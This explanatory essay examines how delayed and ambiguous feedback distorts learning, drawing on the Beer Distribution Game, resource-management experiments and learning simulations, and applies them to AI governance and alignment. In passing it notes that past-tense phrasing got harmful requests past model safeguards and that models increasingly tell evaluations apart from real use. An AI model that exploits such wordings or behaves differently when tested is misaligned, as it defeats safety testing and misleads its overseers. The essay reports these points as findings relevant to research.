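# How delayed and ambiguous feedback distorts learning in AI governance and alignment research

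## What are delayed and ambiguous feedback, and where do they arise in AI?

Feedback is information about an action's result that reaches the person who acted and can change what they do next. Feedback delay is the time between an action and when someone can observe its result. Feedback is ambiguous when the result fits several explanations and so does not show whether the action worked. Delay and ambiguity each make it harder for people to learn, an effect researchers have measured since the 1980s in laboratory tasks such as the Beer Distribution Game, whose players run a supply chain with slow deliveries. In much of the work on AI governance and safety, feedback is both delayed and ambiguous.

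Suppose a regulator drafts a rule this year that requires developers to evaluate frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, before releasing them. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave, and this regulator wants to know whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Legislators will debate the draft for a year or two, and companies will need more time to comply. By then, they will be selling different models. If five years pass and nobody has made such a weapon with a model's help, the regulator will not know whether the rule helped prevent it.

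Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. This is hard partly because a model's behaviour results from training on data rather than from instructions its developers wrote. Suppose a researcher has a new training technique that seems to make a current model more honest, and the evaluations look good. The researcher mostly cares whether the technique will still work on far more capable models, which nobody has built yet, but the laboratory has to choose now whether to rely on it.

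### The four parts of a delay

To learn whether a response to a problem worked, people have to notice the problem, decide what to do, do it, and wait for the effect to show. Each step takes time, for different reasons.

Whether people notice a problem depends on what information they have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped produce, points out that developers know which safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal evaluations. Outsiders often do not, because companies keep much of this information private.

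Deciding takes longer when nobody has settled in advance what would count as a reason to act. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, looked at four prominent frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union. All four can change, but their provisions for change do not specify what information should bring a change about. It is unclear, for instance, what the EU would have to learn before it added a type of AI system to its list of high-risk uses or took one off. (Kolt and colleagues do not regard this as necessarily a flaw, since rules that try to foresee every case have troubles of their own.)

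Decisions about AI take long enough to put into effect that the technology changes in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues observe that major legislation typically needs years, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month. For example, some rules use the amount of computing power spent on training a model to determine its developer's duties. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by spending more computing power each time someone uses it, and a threshold based on training may miss that improvement.

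A rule may also take years to change the number of people harmed, even if every company obeys it from the first day.

Suppose a regulator takes one year to notice a problem, two to decide on a response and one to put it into effect, and the results take another year to show. A full round then lasts five years, so the regulator gets two rounds in a decade. The feedback delay is only two years if we count from the decision, but the regulator lives with the error for all five. A better reporting system that cuts noticing from a year to six months shortens the round by just a tenth. An alignment researcher, by contrast, might take weeks to notice a fault, choose a fix and retrain a model, and nearly all of the delay is the wait for the more capable model on which the technique has to work.

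### Four defects of feedback

Lateness is only one of the things that can go wrong. It helps to keep four defects apart, because they call for different remedies.

Feedback can be late but accurate. If children who grow up using AI systems turn out to write or reason differently as adults, researchers will be able to measure the difference, but not for many years. The delay is a problem only for people who can't wait that long.

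Feedback can be noisy, meaning it varies for reasons unrelated to the action. Researchers have got past models' safeguards by putting a harmful request in the past tense, so a safeguard's test result depends partly on which wordings the tester happened to try. More tests, with more varied wordings, give a steadier estimate.

Feedback can be impossible to attribute to one cause. When a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, the fault may lie with the company that trained the model, the firm that built an application on it, the organisation that deployed the application or the person using it. Bengio and colleagues note that such harms are hard to trace to a specific design choice. Collecting more cases does not help much if the possible causes always occur together, so someone has to vary one while holding the others constant. Delay makes attribution harder because more conditions change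 before the feedback arrives.

Feedback can also fail to come at all. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If no attack follows, its absence won't show whether the safeguards stopped one or nobody was ever going to attempt it.

A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about whether a safeguard works. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year without the safeguard and 0.5% with it, if it works. A year without a catastrophe then has a probability of 0.995 if the safeguard works and 0.99 if it does not, so an observer should multiply the odds that it works by the ratio of the two, about 1.005. Ten such years multiply the odds by about 1.05, which moves an observer who began at 50% to 51%. Starting from even odds, it takes nearly 600 such years to reach odds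 of twenty to one. The figures are invented, but any rare disaster gives a similar result. These years also give a sceptic little evidence that the safeguard was a waste of money.

### Kind and wicked learning environments

In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, Hogarth (2002) called a learning environment *kind* if it gives people accurate and timely feedback on their judgments, and *wicked* if the feedback is missing or misleading. People in wicked environments fail to learn and can also become confident in judgments that are quite wrong.

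The standard example of ambiguous feedback is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who had a reputation for spotting typhoid fever before anyone else could. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, take the story from the medical author Lewis Thomas. The physician believed that the look of the tongue revealed the disease, and went from patient to patient feeling tongues and predicting typhoid. The predictions always came true, because the physician's hands were spreading the infection. The physician got plenty of feedback, but it couldn't expose the mistake because "I can recognise typhoid" and "I am giving people typhoid" led to the same observations.

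Hogarth traces the distinction to his 1978 work with Einhorn, which showed that people's actions can distort the feedback they get. Taking one action can hide what would have happened under another. Regulators face this problem because once a country adopts a rule, they cannot observe what would have happened there without it.

In the 2015 paper, Hogarth and colleagues make the idea more exact by distinguishing the setting in which people learn something from the setting in which they apply it, and asking how well the two match. Their running example is a personnel manager who hires on the basis of a test. The manager never finds out how the low scorers would have done, because they weren't hired. The people who were hired may also have had excellent mentors, which would make the test look better than it is. Or the pool of applicants may have changed since last year without the manager noticing.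 Each of these is a systematic mismatch that makes the environment wicked.

Random error does not make an environment wicked; an environment is still kind if a test predicts performance only roughly. Hogarth and colleagues concede that a very noisy kind environment may allow worse predictions than some wicked ones. The distinction is useful because a larger sample reduces random error but may not reduce a systematic mismatch.

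The distinction that matters most for AI is between evaluations before release, where developers learn about a model, and real use, where they apply what they learned. Bengio and colleagues report that models have increasingly been telling the two apart. They also describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about the same on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. A developer who relied on those benchmarks could have added more questions and grown more confident without discovering the problem.

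AI models keep changing. Hogarth and colleagues allow that a changing environment can still be kind if people can learn the pattern of change from experience, as they do with the seasons. AI seems to be a mixed case. One broad measure of how well a model has learned its training data improves along a fairly smooth curve as developers add data and computing power, but Kolt and colleagues stress that a new model's particular abilities remain hard to predict. Regulators and alignment researchers worry mostly about those particular abilities.

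### The evidence dilemma and the Collingridge dilemma

Policymakers face decisions about a new technology before there is strong evidence about its benefits or risks. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. If policymakers act early, they may adopt useless or harmful rules, which may then become entrenched. If they wait for conclusive evidence, serious harm may come first. Bengio and colleagues do not say which mistake is worse, and they make no policy recommendations.

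People often conflate this dilemma with an older one, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, set out in a 1980 book. While a technology is young, society can still change it easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. But, as Collingridge wrote, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then people have arranged their work and investments around the technology, and many will fight to keep it as it is.

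In Collingridge's dilemma, the risk of waiting is that society loses the power to change course, while in the evidence dilemma it is the harm that happens in the meantime. If governments could cheaply redesign or withdraw any AI system at any date, Collingridge's dilemma would disappear. The evidence dilemma would remain, because people could still get hurt before the evidence came in, and a hasty rule could still do damage. Collingridge also worried about a technology becoming too entrenched for society to change, while Bengio and colleagues worry about a bad rule becoming entrenched.

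The remedies therefore differ too. Faster evidence would ease both dilemmas, but Collingridge emphasised choosing technologies that let people discover and fix mistakes quickly and at little cost. Genus and Stirling list the features that he thought made this harder: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI has at least some of these features, including hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres. Nobody can recall a model, either, once its developer has published it for anyone to download.

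Kolt and colleagues conclude that regulators need to be able to act early. They argue that the case for strong intervention can weaken as the evidence improves, because by then the intervention may no longer work. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders does the most good before the disease has spread and before anyone knows much about it. This seems right for harms that spread by themselves and that an early measure would stop. But a regulator acting early doesn't yet know whether it faces such a harm.

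In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that industrial democracies did remarkably well at controlling risks. This history refutes the extreme form of Collingridge's dilemma, which implies that nobody can ever control a technology's risks. Sometimes the technology was new but harmed people or the environment in a familiar way, as with most air pollutants, so regulators did not need to wait for unexpected harm. In civil aviation, where disasters are rare, operators keep meticulous track of failures that kill nobody, which gives them steady feedback about possible accidents before they happen.

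Parson also describes the cases that go badly: risks that work through newly identified mechanisms, risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, and technologies whose capabilities are diffuse and loosely defined. General-purpose AI arguably fits all three descriptions. Even in the successes, regulation often lagged for years before catching up. Societies put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards, and Parson counts that as success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

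## How badly do people manage systems with delays?

Regulators and alignment researchers often get feedback that is at once late, noisy and hard to attribute. In a laboratory, experimenters can study delay with most of the other problems removed. Because they write the rules of the simulated system, they can also calculate how well a player could have done. Most players do far worse. In the best-known experiment, teams spent ten times as much as they would have by following a simple rule.

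### The Beer Distribution Game

Teachers at MIT created the Beer Distribution Game around 1960 for management students. Thousands of people, from high-school students to chief executives, had played it by the time Sterman used it as an experiment in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987).

Four players run a supply chain. Customers buy beer from a retailer, who orders it from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. Each week, every player ships what the customer below has asked for, if there is enough in stock, and decides how much to order from the supplier above. The order takes time to reach the supplier and the beer takes time to come back. The whole trip lasts about four weeks, or longer if the supplier has run out. (The factory brews its own beer, which takes three weeks, and can brew as much as it likes.)

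Players pay 50 cents a week for each case in stock and a dollar for each case they owe but can't deliver. The four players try to minimize their total cost, but they aren't allowed to discuss the game, and only the retailer sees customer demand. In Sterman's version, each player put a dollar into a pot, and the team with the lowest cost won the pot.

Everyone starts with 12 cases in stock and four cases a week moving through the chain. In week 5, customers begin ordering eight cases a week and continue at that rate. This is the only outside change. A good team would let its stocks dip, order somewhat more than eight for a while to refill them, and then settle at eight.

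Sterman collected 48 games over four years and analysed the 11 whose handwritten records were free of serious errors. These games had 44 players, who were business executives and students at MIT's management school. Records of the games with the largest swings were slightly more likely to contain errors, so the 11 games probably make players look a little better than they were.

The average team spent $2,028. As a benchmark, Sterman simulated a simple ordering rule that used only the information the players had, and searched for the settings that minimized its cost, which came to $204. A better strategy might have cost even less.

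| Position | Average peak in weekly orders (cases) | Average cost | Benchmark cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 15 | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | 27 | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | 32 | $380 | $54 |

The retailer's stock usually ran out first, then the wholesaler's, and so on up the chain. Players who were running out ordered more, and the swings in orders grew with each step away from the customer. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, though customers never wanted more than eight. Backlogs were worst between weeks 20 and 25. Then the beer arrived, stocks rose to an average peak of 40 cases, and the players cut their orders sharply.

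### The ordering rule

To find out what the players were doing wrong, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's orders:

orders = expected losses + α(S′ − stock − β × supply line)

If the result is negative, the player orders nothing. Losses are the cases that leave the player's stock, so expected losses are what the player thinks the customer below will order. S′ is a target. The supply line is everything the player has ordered but not yet received. α is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to make up each week. β is the share of the supply line that the player takes into account, from 0 if they ignore orders until they arrive to 1 if they count every case on order.

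Sterman illustrates β = 0 with a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter walks past, until the first one arrives.

Suppose, ignoring expected losses, that a player's stock is 10 cases short of the target, beer takes four weeks to arrive, and α = 1. A player with β = 1 orders 10 cases in the first week, sees that they cover the gap, and orders nothing more. A player with β = 0 sees the same gap every week and orders 10 cases each time, so 40 cases are on their way before the first delivery. A player with β = 0.34 orders 10 cases, then 6.6, then 4.4, then 2.9, for a total of about 24.

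Over a delay of *n* weeks, this player orders the shortfall multiplied by (1 − (1 − β)ⁿ)/β. If the delay doubles to eight weeks, the total rises from 24 to 28 for β = 0.34 and from 40 to 80 for β = 0, but stays at 10 for β = 1. So each added week of delay increases over-ordering by a player who ignores the supply line, but not by one who counts all of it.

The 44 players' β averaged 0.34, and only five of them counted more than two thirds of the supply line. The best settings in Sterman's simulations were α = 1 and β = 1. When fitted to each player, the rule explained 71% of the variation in orders on average, a good fit given that no player was consciously using it.

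The players were at least cautious. Their α averaged 0.26, so they tried to close only about a quarter of a gap each week. A player with that α and a β of 0.34 would order about nine cases in the first four weeks of the example and just under twelve in all, a small overshoot. But the example holds the delay and the demand fixed, and in the game both changed in ways that hurt the players. When a supplier ran out, deliveries took longer. Each player's extra orders also looked like extra demand to their supplier, who then ordered even more.

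Two factories show how much the supply line matters. The factory player on the Grizzly team had an α of 0.65 and a β of zero. When the distributor raised its orders from 4 cases to 20, this player raised the factory's orders from 4 to 50. The factory's stock later peaked at 69 cases, and after week 25 the distributor ordered only about five a week. The factory player on the Suds team faced a distributor whose orders reached 50, but counted the whole supply line and cut back before the backlog peaked. That factory's orders varied less than the orders it received.

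After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew a wave, with demand climbing to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsing. They blamed the customers for a cycle that they and their teammates had created, and some refused to believe the real figures. Sterman calls such errors *misperceptions of feedback*, meaning that people misjudge how their own actions, together with delays and accumulations, drive the system they are trying to control.

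### Playing alone with full information

The beer players had some excuses. They could not see most of the chain or talk to one another, and a sensible player could lose a lot of money because of a bad player. Sterman (1989), in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, removed those excuses by having 49 people play a different game alone. The computer always displayed every variable, and players could take as long as they liked. The players included students, many of whom had studied economics or control theory; professional economists and scientists; and executives with experience of real investment decisions, several of them company presidents or chief executives.

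Each player ran the whole industry that makes capital equipment, such as machine tools. The industry sells equipment to consumer-goods firms, but it also needs equipment itself, which it must order from itself and wait for. Early in the game, orders from the consumer-goods firms rose from 450 to 500 units per period (a period stood for two years) and stayed there. The player's score was the average gap between the production the industry needed and its production capacity, so lower was better.

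The players averaged a score of 591, 31 times the best possible score of 19. Excluding one disastrous game, they still averaged 432. The best player scored 78. Only four of the 49 players brought the industry back into balance within the game's 36 periods. The rest typically built far too much capacity, waited decades of simulated time for it to wear out, let it fall too low and started again.

In 27 of the 49 games, Sterman found no sign that the player accounted for the supply line. Players also failed to anticipate that ordering equipment to relieve a shortage makes the shortage worse at first, because the industry buys from itself. They were confused when this happened, and then shocked when demand dropped just as they caught up with it.

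The second mistake seems to have been essential to the cycles. When Sterman simulated a player with average settings but cut the link between the player's orders and total demand, the industry settled quickly without oscillating. So the players' habits would have served them well if their orders had not fed back into the demand they faced.

### How much of this is due to delay?

Neither game shows how much harm the delays did, because every player faced the same ones. Diehl (1989) tried to measure this in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* by varying the delay. Thirteen MIT students managed a simulated firm, trying to keep its inventory steady without changing production too sharply. In most trials, their production also affected sales, raising them in some trials and lowering them in others. Diehl varied the strength of this effect and whether it came at once, after two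 periods or after four. Nine students completed all 13 conditions.

The students did worse when the side effect was stronger, but the length of the delay made no detectable difference. Diehl divided the lowest possible cost by each student's actual cost, so a perfect score would be 1. Averaged over the different side-effect strengths, students scored 0.55 with no delay, 0.55 with a two-period delay and 0.53 with a four-period delay. They also did much better at this game than Sterman's players did at theirs. In 41% of trials, the cost was within 50% of the optimum.

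This is evidence against the view that longer delays always make people do worse, but it is weaker than it looks. Nine students are too few to rule out a modest effect. Diehl also delayed only the side effect on sales. Changes in production still affected inventory immediately, so the students had no supply line to forget, which was the main problem in the Beer Game. Unlike regulators, they also knew the strength and the delay before each trial.

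Diehl and Sterman (1995), in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, varied both factors again and found that people did worse with longer delays and with stronger feedback. Paich and Sterman (1992), in *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, also found that stronger feedback hurt performance, in a very different game. They had 122 students launch a new product and set its price and the firm's production capacity over ten simulated years. Capacity took about a year to adjust. When buyers recruited other buyers quickly and the product lasted a long time, sales boomed and then collapsed, and students fell much further short of what they could have earned. Their scores improved with practice, but the harm from strong feedback did not shrink.

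Researchers also dispute whether people misunderstand these systems or merely struggle with how experimenters present them. Atkins, Wood and Rutgers suggest in *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* that tables of figures overload people and make it hard to picture what is going on. In their inventory task, people who saw graphs did better than people who saw tables. Presentation probably explains some of the poor results, but it can't explain all of them, because players in the capital-investment game could call up a graph of the game's full history before each decision.

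### Fires, fish and reindeer

People find some delays much easier to manage than others. Berndt Brehmer, a Swedish psychologist, studied this with a simulated forest fire. The participant plays a fire chief who looks at a map of 324 squares of forest and sends out up to eight firefighting units. The fire spreads while the units drive to it, so the chief has to send enough units for the fire they will find on arrival.

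Brehmer's earlier experiments also included dead time, when nothing happens after an order, and late reports from the units. According to Brehmer and Nählinder's *Achieving what cannot be done*, people soon learned to cope with driving time by responding fast and sending many units, but they had considerable trouble with dead time and late reports. This may be because people can watch a unit driving and a fire spreading, but have to infer the other delays.

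Brehmer and Nählinder then asked whether people had learned how long the visible delays were or had just learned to send everything. They gave ten students 28 fires each. A nearby fire needed one unit and a distant one four. The students sent an average of 3.2 units to nearby fires and 4.2 to distant ones. The students also used the time before each fire to spread their units over the map, so that some would be close wherever it broke out. In a second experiment, with forty students, those who could not move units beforehand did not distinguish between nearby and distant fires.

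The students never learned the delay precisely, but they reduced their need to know it by putting units in place beforehand. This is a more hopeful result than Sterman's. The strategy is wasteful when most fires are small, but it works even if the chief has no idea how long a unit takes to arrive.

For *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, the Norwegian economist Erling Moxnes gave each of 83 people, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, sole ownership of a simulated fish stock. They invested too much, ending up on average with 60% more fishing capacity than they needed, and reduced the stock to 15% below its best level. Sole ownership ruled out economists' usual explanation for overfishing, the tragedy of the commons, in which each fisher keeps the whole gain from an extra catch but shares the loss with everyone else. The error was much smaller than the beer players', but these people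 knew about fish and had nobody to compete against.

Moxnes's *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource* describes a second experiment, in which 48 people set the number of reindeer allowed in a district of northern Norway for 12 years. Earlier herds had eaten most of the lichen. The best policy was to cut the herd hard at once, wait for the lichen to grow back and then keep more animals. Every participant kept too many reindeer. On average they earned 29% of what they could have, and half earned less than 10%. Those who did better tended to adjust the herd to recent changes in the lichen, about a year and a half late.

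Some participants also received exact figures for how fast the lichen would regrow at each level. They earned 43% of the possible income, compared with 15% for those without the figures. An explanation of how lichen accumulates and how grazing depletes it had no significant effect on its own. Moxnes suspects that people used the figures to adjust a guess they had already made, and that the figures would have helped less if they had been highly uncertain, as figures for most AI risks are.

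Better instructions may help more than this suggests. *Simulation-enhanced descriptions of dynamic problems* repeated a version of the reindeer task with a small interactive model of how lichen grows, and participants made smaller errors from the first trial. In a separate harvesting experiment, reported in *Social Dilemmas are Only Part of the Story to Explain Overharvesting*, most people who had a resource to themselves were also far from the optimal strategy, and their distance from it was related to how well they had understood the instructions. Some of the apparent misunderstanding of delays may therefore be confusion about the task.

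### From the laboratory to an institution

Unlike a student who has bet a dollar on a game, a regulator has staff who keep records, statisticians who can build models, and months to decide. These advantages may or may not be enough to prevent the mistakes people make in the games.

Inexperience does not seem to explain the poor results. Executives took part in both of Sterman's experiments, and Moxnes tested people who worked in fisheries. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi et al., 2026) cites three earlier studies in which experienced managers and students got comparable results in the Beer Game. But how executives perform in a 90-minute game may not show how institutions perform.

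Sterman doubts that real managers forget what they have ordered. A firm can look up its outstanding orders, just as a regulator can look up the rules it has passed that are not yet in force. But Sterman argues that nobody may know the total for the whole market. When offices are scarce, each property developer knows about its own new building but not about all the others opening the same year. Sterman points out that several of the most unstable markets, including commercial construction and farm commodities, combine long delays with poor knowledge of what everyone else has begun.

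Something similar could happen in AI policy. After a serious incident, a company might add safeguards while its own government drafts a law and a neighbouring government drafts a different one. All three would be responding to the same gap, but each might take only its own response into account. An agreed public list of measures under way might solve this problem, but better internal records would not.

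The evidence from whole economies fits this account but does not prove it. Sterman compared American production of consumer goods, intermediate goods and raw materials from 1947 to 1987. Production of raw materials, the stage furthest from the consumer, varied the most around its trend (a standard deviation of 10%, against about 6% for consumer goods), and its swings came later, as in the Beer Game. But production of intermediate goods hardly varied more than that of consumer goods, and business cycles have many other causes. Sterman says settling the question would require studying decisions inside individual firms.

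*Challenges for sustainability* (Moxnes, 2023) reports an experiment in which expert advice to act early counteracted people's habit of waiting to see what happens, but misleading advice removed most of the gain. A policymaker who can't tell good advice from misleading advice may therefore get little from having more advisers. On AI, many of the best-informed advisers work for AI companies.

An institution's speed also matters. A player in the beer game can order again every week while the last order is still on its way. A legislature that takes two years to pass a law is less likely to add a second measure before the first has had time to work, though it risks doing nothing for too long. An AI developer that changes its training every few weeks, but waits months to learn how well the last change worked, is in a position much more like the beer player's.

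There is no good reason to expect the tenfold cost to carry over to a ministry or a laboratory, because Diehl's results show that the size of the error depends on the details of the game. Institutions seem more likely to share the tendency behind the error, which is to treat a measure that has not worked yet as too weak. A regulator may also never find out what a rule did, whereas a player in the beer game who orders 10 cases will eventually see 10 cases arrive.

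### Do AI agents make the same mistake?

If people handle delays badly, an institution might want to hand some of these decisions to AI agents. Long and colleagues tested this option by having language models play all four roles in the Beer Game and comparing the models' costs with those of more than 100 students at Georgia Tech.

In the best set-up, the AI teams' costs over 30 games averaged as much as 80% below the students'. The teams used a small model, Qwen-3 4B, with instructions the researchers had refined. A central coordinator shared information among the four agents, and fixed limits kept them from placing extreme orders. Players in the ordinary game have neither shared information nor these limits, so the 80% doesn't measure the model's judgment alone.

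Without shared information, many older models had costs about ten times those of the human teams. Newer models did much better. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%, and Qwen-3 4B's costs were over 65% lower than GPT-5 mini's. These are all small models, and the strongest agents of late 2026 are far more capable, so the results may well understate what AI can now do in this game.

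The agents were also unreliable. When Long and colleagues ran an identical game repeatedly, a model could do well on average and still place some very expensive orders. The variation grew over time and from the retailer up to the factory, because a small difference in an early order changed the stocks and backlogs that every later decision depended on. The researchers call this *agent bullwhip*, after the *bullwhip effect*, in which swings in orders grow as they travel up a supply chain. Asking a model the same question several times and combining its answers did not eliminate the problem. Further training on simulated supply chains reduced it a great deal, and limits on orders also helped.

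An agent could run up high costs by ignoring the supply line, forecasting demand badly, or misunderstanding the rules. Two of the models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke basic ordering rules more than a quarter of the time. To test directly whether agents ignore the supply line, researchers could fit Sterman's rule to their orders and see whether their β is closer to 1 than the human average of 0.34.

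A 2026 pilot study, *Do LLM-based AI agents missteer accumulation processes like humans?*, tests the underlying mistake more directly. ChatGPT agents and people each managed a simulated production process for 25 days, choosing each day's input to make the output match a target. Work could pile up at two points in the process. The agents did better than the people, but both did poorly compared with a simple rule based on Little's law, which says that the average amount of work in a process equals the rate at which it arrives multiplied by the average time it spends there. A player in the beer game can use the same law to work out how much should be on order. If they need eight cases a week and delivery takes four weeks, they should have 32 cases on order.

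## Why does experience fail to correct the errors?

Experience can correct a mistake only if people can trace bad results back to it. When results come late or fit several explanations, people may draw the wrong conclusion, act on it and then see what looks like confirmation. So even if practice helps people who do badly in the Beer Distribution Game, years of it may not correct the errors of regulators and researchers.

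Some of the clearest evidence comes from simulated learners, because an experimenter can give them decades of practice and knows exactly what they believe.

### An easy task with one delay

Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, in *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, wanted to know how much harm a delay does when the rest of a task is easy. They simulated a manager who divides 100 units of a resource, such as hours of staff time, among three activities in every period. If A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the amounts each activity gets, then

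payoff = A₁^(1/2) × A₂^(1/3) × A₃^(1/6)

The best split matches the exponents, so half the resource goes to the first activity, a third to the second and a sixth to the third. The payoff has a single peak, and any step straight towards it raises the payoff. Even an equal three-way split earns 92% of the best payoff, and a random split earns 74.5% on average. The formula never changes, and the manager sees every payoff immediately and without error.

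They gave this task to four kinds of learner.

| Learner | How it learns | Average payoff with no delay (% of best) | Points lost per period of error about the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Does more of whatever came before large payoffs, and slowly forgets old ones | 93.8 | 0.7 |
| Myopic search | Tries nearby splits at random and drifts towards any that beat the recent average | 97.4 | 1.2 |
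| Correlation | Shifts towards activities that have risen and fallen with the payoff | 99.8 | 1.8 |
| Regression | Has the correct formula and estimates the exponents from all past results | 99.7 | 2.6 |

All four also experiment by varying their split at random, and they do so less once experimenting stops bringing improvements. They have 240 periods to learn, or 20 years if a period is a month. When every activity brings its benefits immediately, all four get close to the best split.

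Rahmandad and colleagues then delayed the effect of the first activity, the most important one, by up to 16 periods, but the learners still treated it as immediate. As the delay grew, the average payoffs of all four learners fell below 74.5%, worse than a manager would have done by picking a split at random on the first day and never changing it. The two more sophisticated learners did worse than the random split only at longer delays.

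If the manager divides the other two activities' share sensibly, the payoff is proportional to the square root of (amount on the main activity × amount on the rest). Suppose the manager starts at the best split, with 50 units on the main activity and 50 on the rest, then moves 10 units away from the main activity. The payoff first rises by about 10%, because the other activities respond at once while the main one still has the effect of its old 50 units. When the cut takes effect, the payoff falls to 2% below where it started, but by then the manager has made other changes and blames those. A manager who keeps cutting the main activity because of these early gains, until it gets only 10 units, will earn 60% of the best payoff.

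Many of the learners also stopped looking for a better split. If the manager makes changes slowly, the delayed losses from old cuts start to offset the immediate gains from new ones. Eventually every change seems to make things worse, so the manager concludes that the current split is the best available and stops experimenting.

### The mistake is about the delay

The learners failed because they were wrong about the delay, more than because the delay was long. In 3,000 further simulations, Rahmandad and colleagues varied the true delay and the believed delay separately. Every learner lost more the further its belief was from the truth, as the last column of the table gives. For a given error, a longer delay clearly hurt only the correlation learner. (These estimates are rough, since the statistical fits explained less than a third of the variation in payoffs.)

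In the published version of the study (Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, 2009), all four learners reliably found the best split when they judged the delay correctly. The earlier version had left this in some doubt, because a learner that allows for a three-period delay finds out what it should have done three periods ago, and has changed its split since then. When the learners misjudged the delay, they learned much more slowly, and often either wandered without settling or settled on a poor split.

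Simulated managers with a false belief did badly, but they had no way to question it, as a sensible manager presumably would. Rahmandad and colleagues accept that they did not model this, but they doubt that questioning the belief would be easy. Researchers took decades to agree on how long the delay in capital investment is. A manager who has settled on a poor split also has no reason to suspect a problem, because the manager cannot tell from the results how much better another split would be.

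I think this reply is stronger for AI than for factories.

Nobody can tell an alignment researcher whether a flaw in a training technique will show up in the next model or three models later, whereas a plant manager can ask other plants how long an improvement programme usually takes.

### Why longer delays are so much harder to learn from

The learners in that simulation only had to find a good split and keep to it. Often the order of actions also matters, because one action prepares for a later one. *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* (Rahmandad, 2008) simulated organisations that had to learn such sequences from scratch.

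In each period the organisation chooses one of three actions, and its payoff depends on that action and on its actions in the previous K periods. There are 3ᴷ possible histories, and the organisation has to learn the value of each action after each history, which makes 3ᴷ⁺¹ values. It has nine values to learn if the delay is one period, 243 if it is four and 2,187 if it is six.

Learning time grew almost as fast. Even after Rahmandad tuned the learners' settings to suit each delay, each added period of delay multiplied the time they took to settle by about 2.8. They needed 64 periods with a delay of one and 9,065 with a delay of six. If a period is a month, those times are about five years and 755 years. Real organisations would not need centuries because they have theories about how their actions work, but a theory has to be quite good to help much. With a delay of four, learners that started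 with the correct values settled in 343 periods. Those whose starting values were half right and half random took 1,712, hardly fewer than the 1,830 needed when all the values were random.

Long delays also make the early steps of a good strategy look worthless. With a delay of three, the best strategy is to take one action three times, earning nothing, and then take another that earns 1. Suppose the organisation starts by valuing every step at zero. After each step, it sets that step's value to the payoff it just received plus half the value of the best next step. The first time it completes the sequence, it learns only that the last step is worth something. The second time, it learns that the third step is worth 0.5, because it leads to the last one. It has to complete the sequence four times before the first step seems worth taking. An organisation choosing at random gets all four steps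 right only once in 81 attempts, and most give up on the early steps long before they have done so four times.

At the end of the tuned simulations, 76% of organisations with a delay of one were following the best strategy, compared with 5.5% for a delay of three and 1.3% for a delay of six. The others had mostly settled into routines that produced some reward. When Rahmandad examined ten organisations with a delay of four, each repeated its own cycle of actions, and only one had found the best cycle.

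More exploration helped a great deal. When organisations spent the first 60% of their time trying all actions equally, whatever the results, at least 84% found the best strategy at every delay. But with a delay of six, this took a run of 24,000 periods, and a regulator can't spend most of its time trying rules it believes are bad.

Exploration helped much less when organisations already had firm beliefs. In another test, Rahmandad changed the payoffs halfway through. The organisations did worse after the change, and going back to exploring as much as a new organisation would made almost no difference, because their old beliefs soon steered the exploration. This is discouraging for anyone regulating AI, where the payoffs change all the time.

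### Fast and slow strategies in a simulated firm

To see whether people make similar mistakes, Rahmandad and Michael Shayne Gary, a management researcher, had people run a simulated service firm. Players decided how much to pay employees and how to structure their work. Two strategies work well in the simulation, a "low road" of low pay and simple, narrow jobs, and a "high road" of high pay and more complex work. In *If higher pay is profitable, why is it so rare?*, Rahmandad and Ton had found that the same two strategies work well in a model they built from a few real cases.

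The experimenters made the high road 50% more profitable in the long run. It costs money at first, though, because the firm has to build a capable workforce before it benefits. Cutting staff costs raises profits almost immediately.

*Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, a 2018 account of the first experiment, describes 249 participants recruited online, who were kept from an initial 859 because they passed a strict test of attention and understanding. The experimenters randomly assigned each participant short or long delays, and profits with or without random noise. Participants ran the firm for four rounds of 24 simulated quarters, then chose the strategy they thought would do best in the long run, with a financial incentive to get it right.

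Long delays pushed people towards the low road, and most participants ended up near it. Long delays alone reduced the performance of the chosen strategies more than twice as much as noise alone did. Adding noise to long delays made little further difference, perhaps because noise can only prevent learning that would otherwise have happened.

Performance still varied greatly between individuals, and delay, noise and participants' backgrounds together accounted for just 7% of that variation. The experiment also can't show that real firms are wrong to take the low road, since the experimenters decided which strategy would be better.

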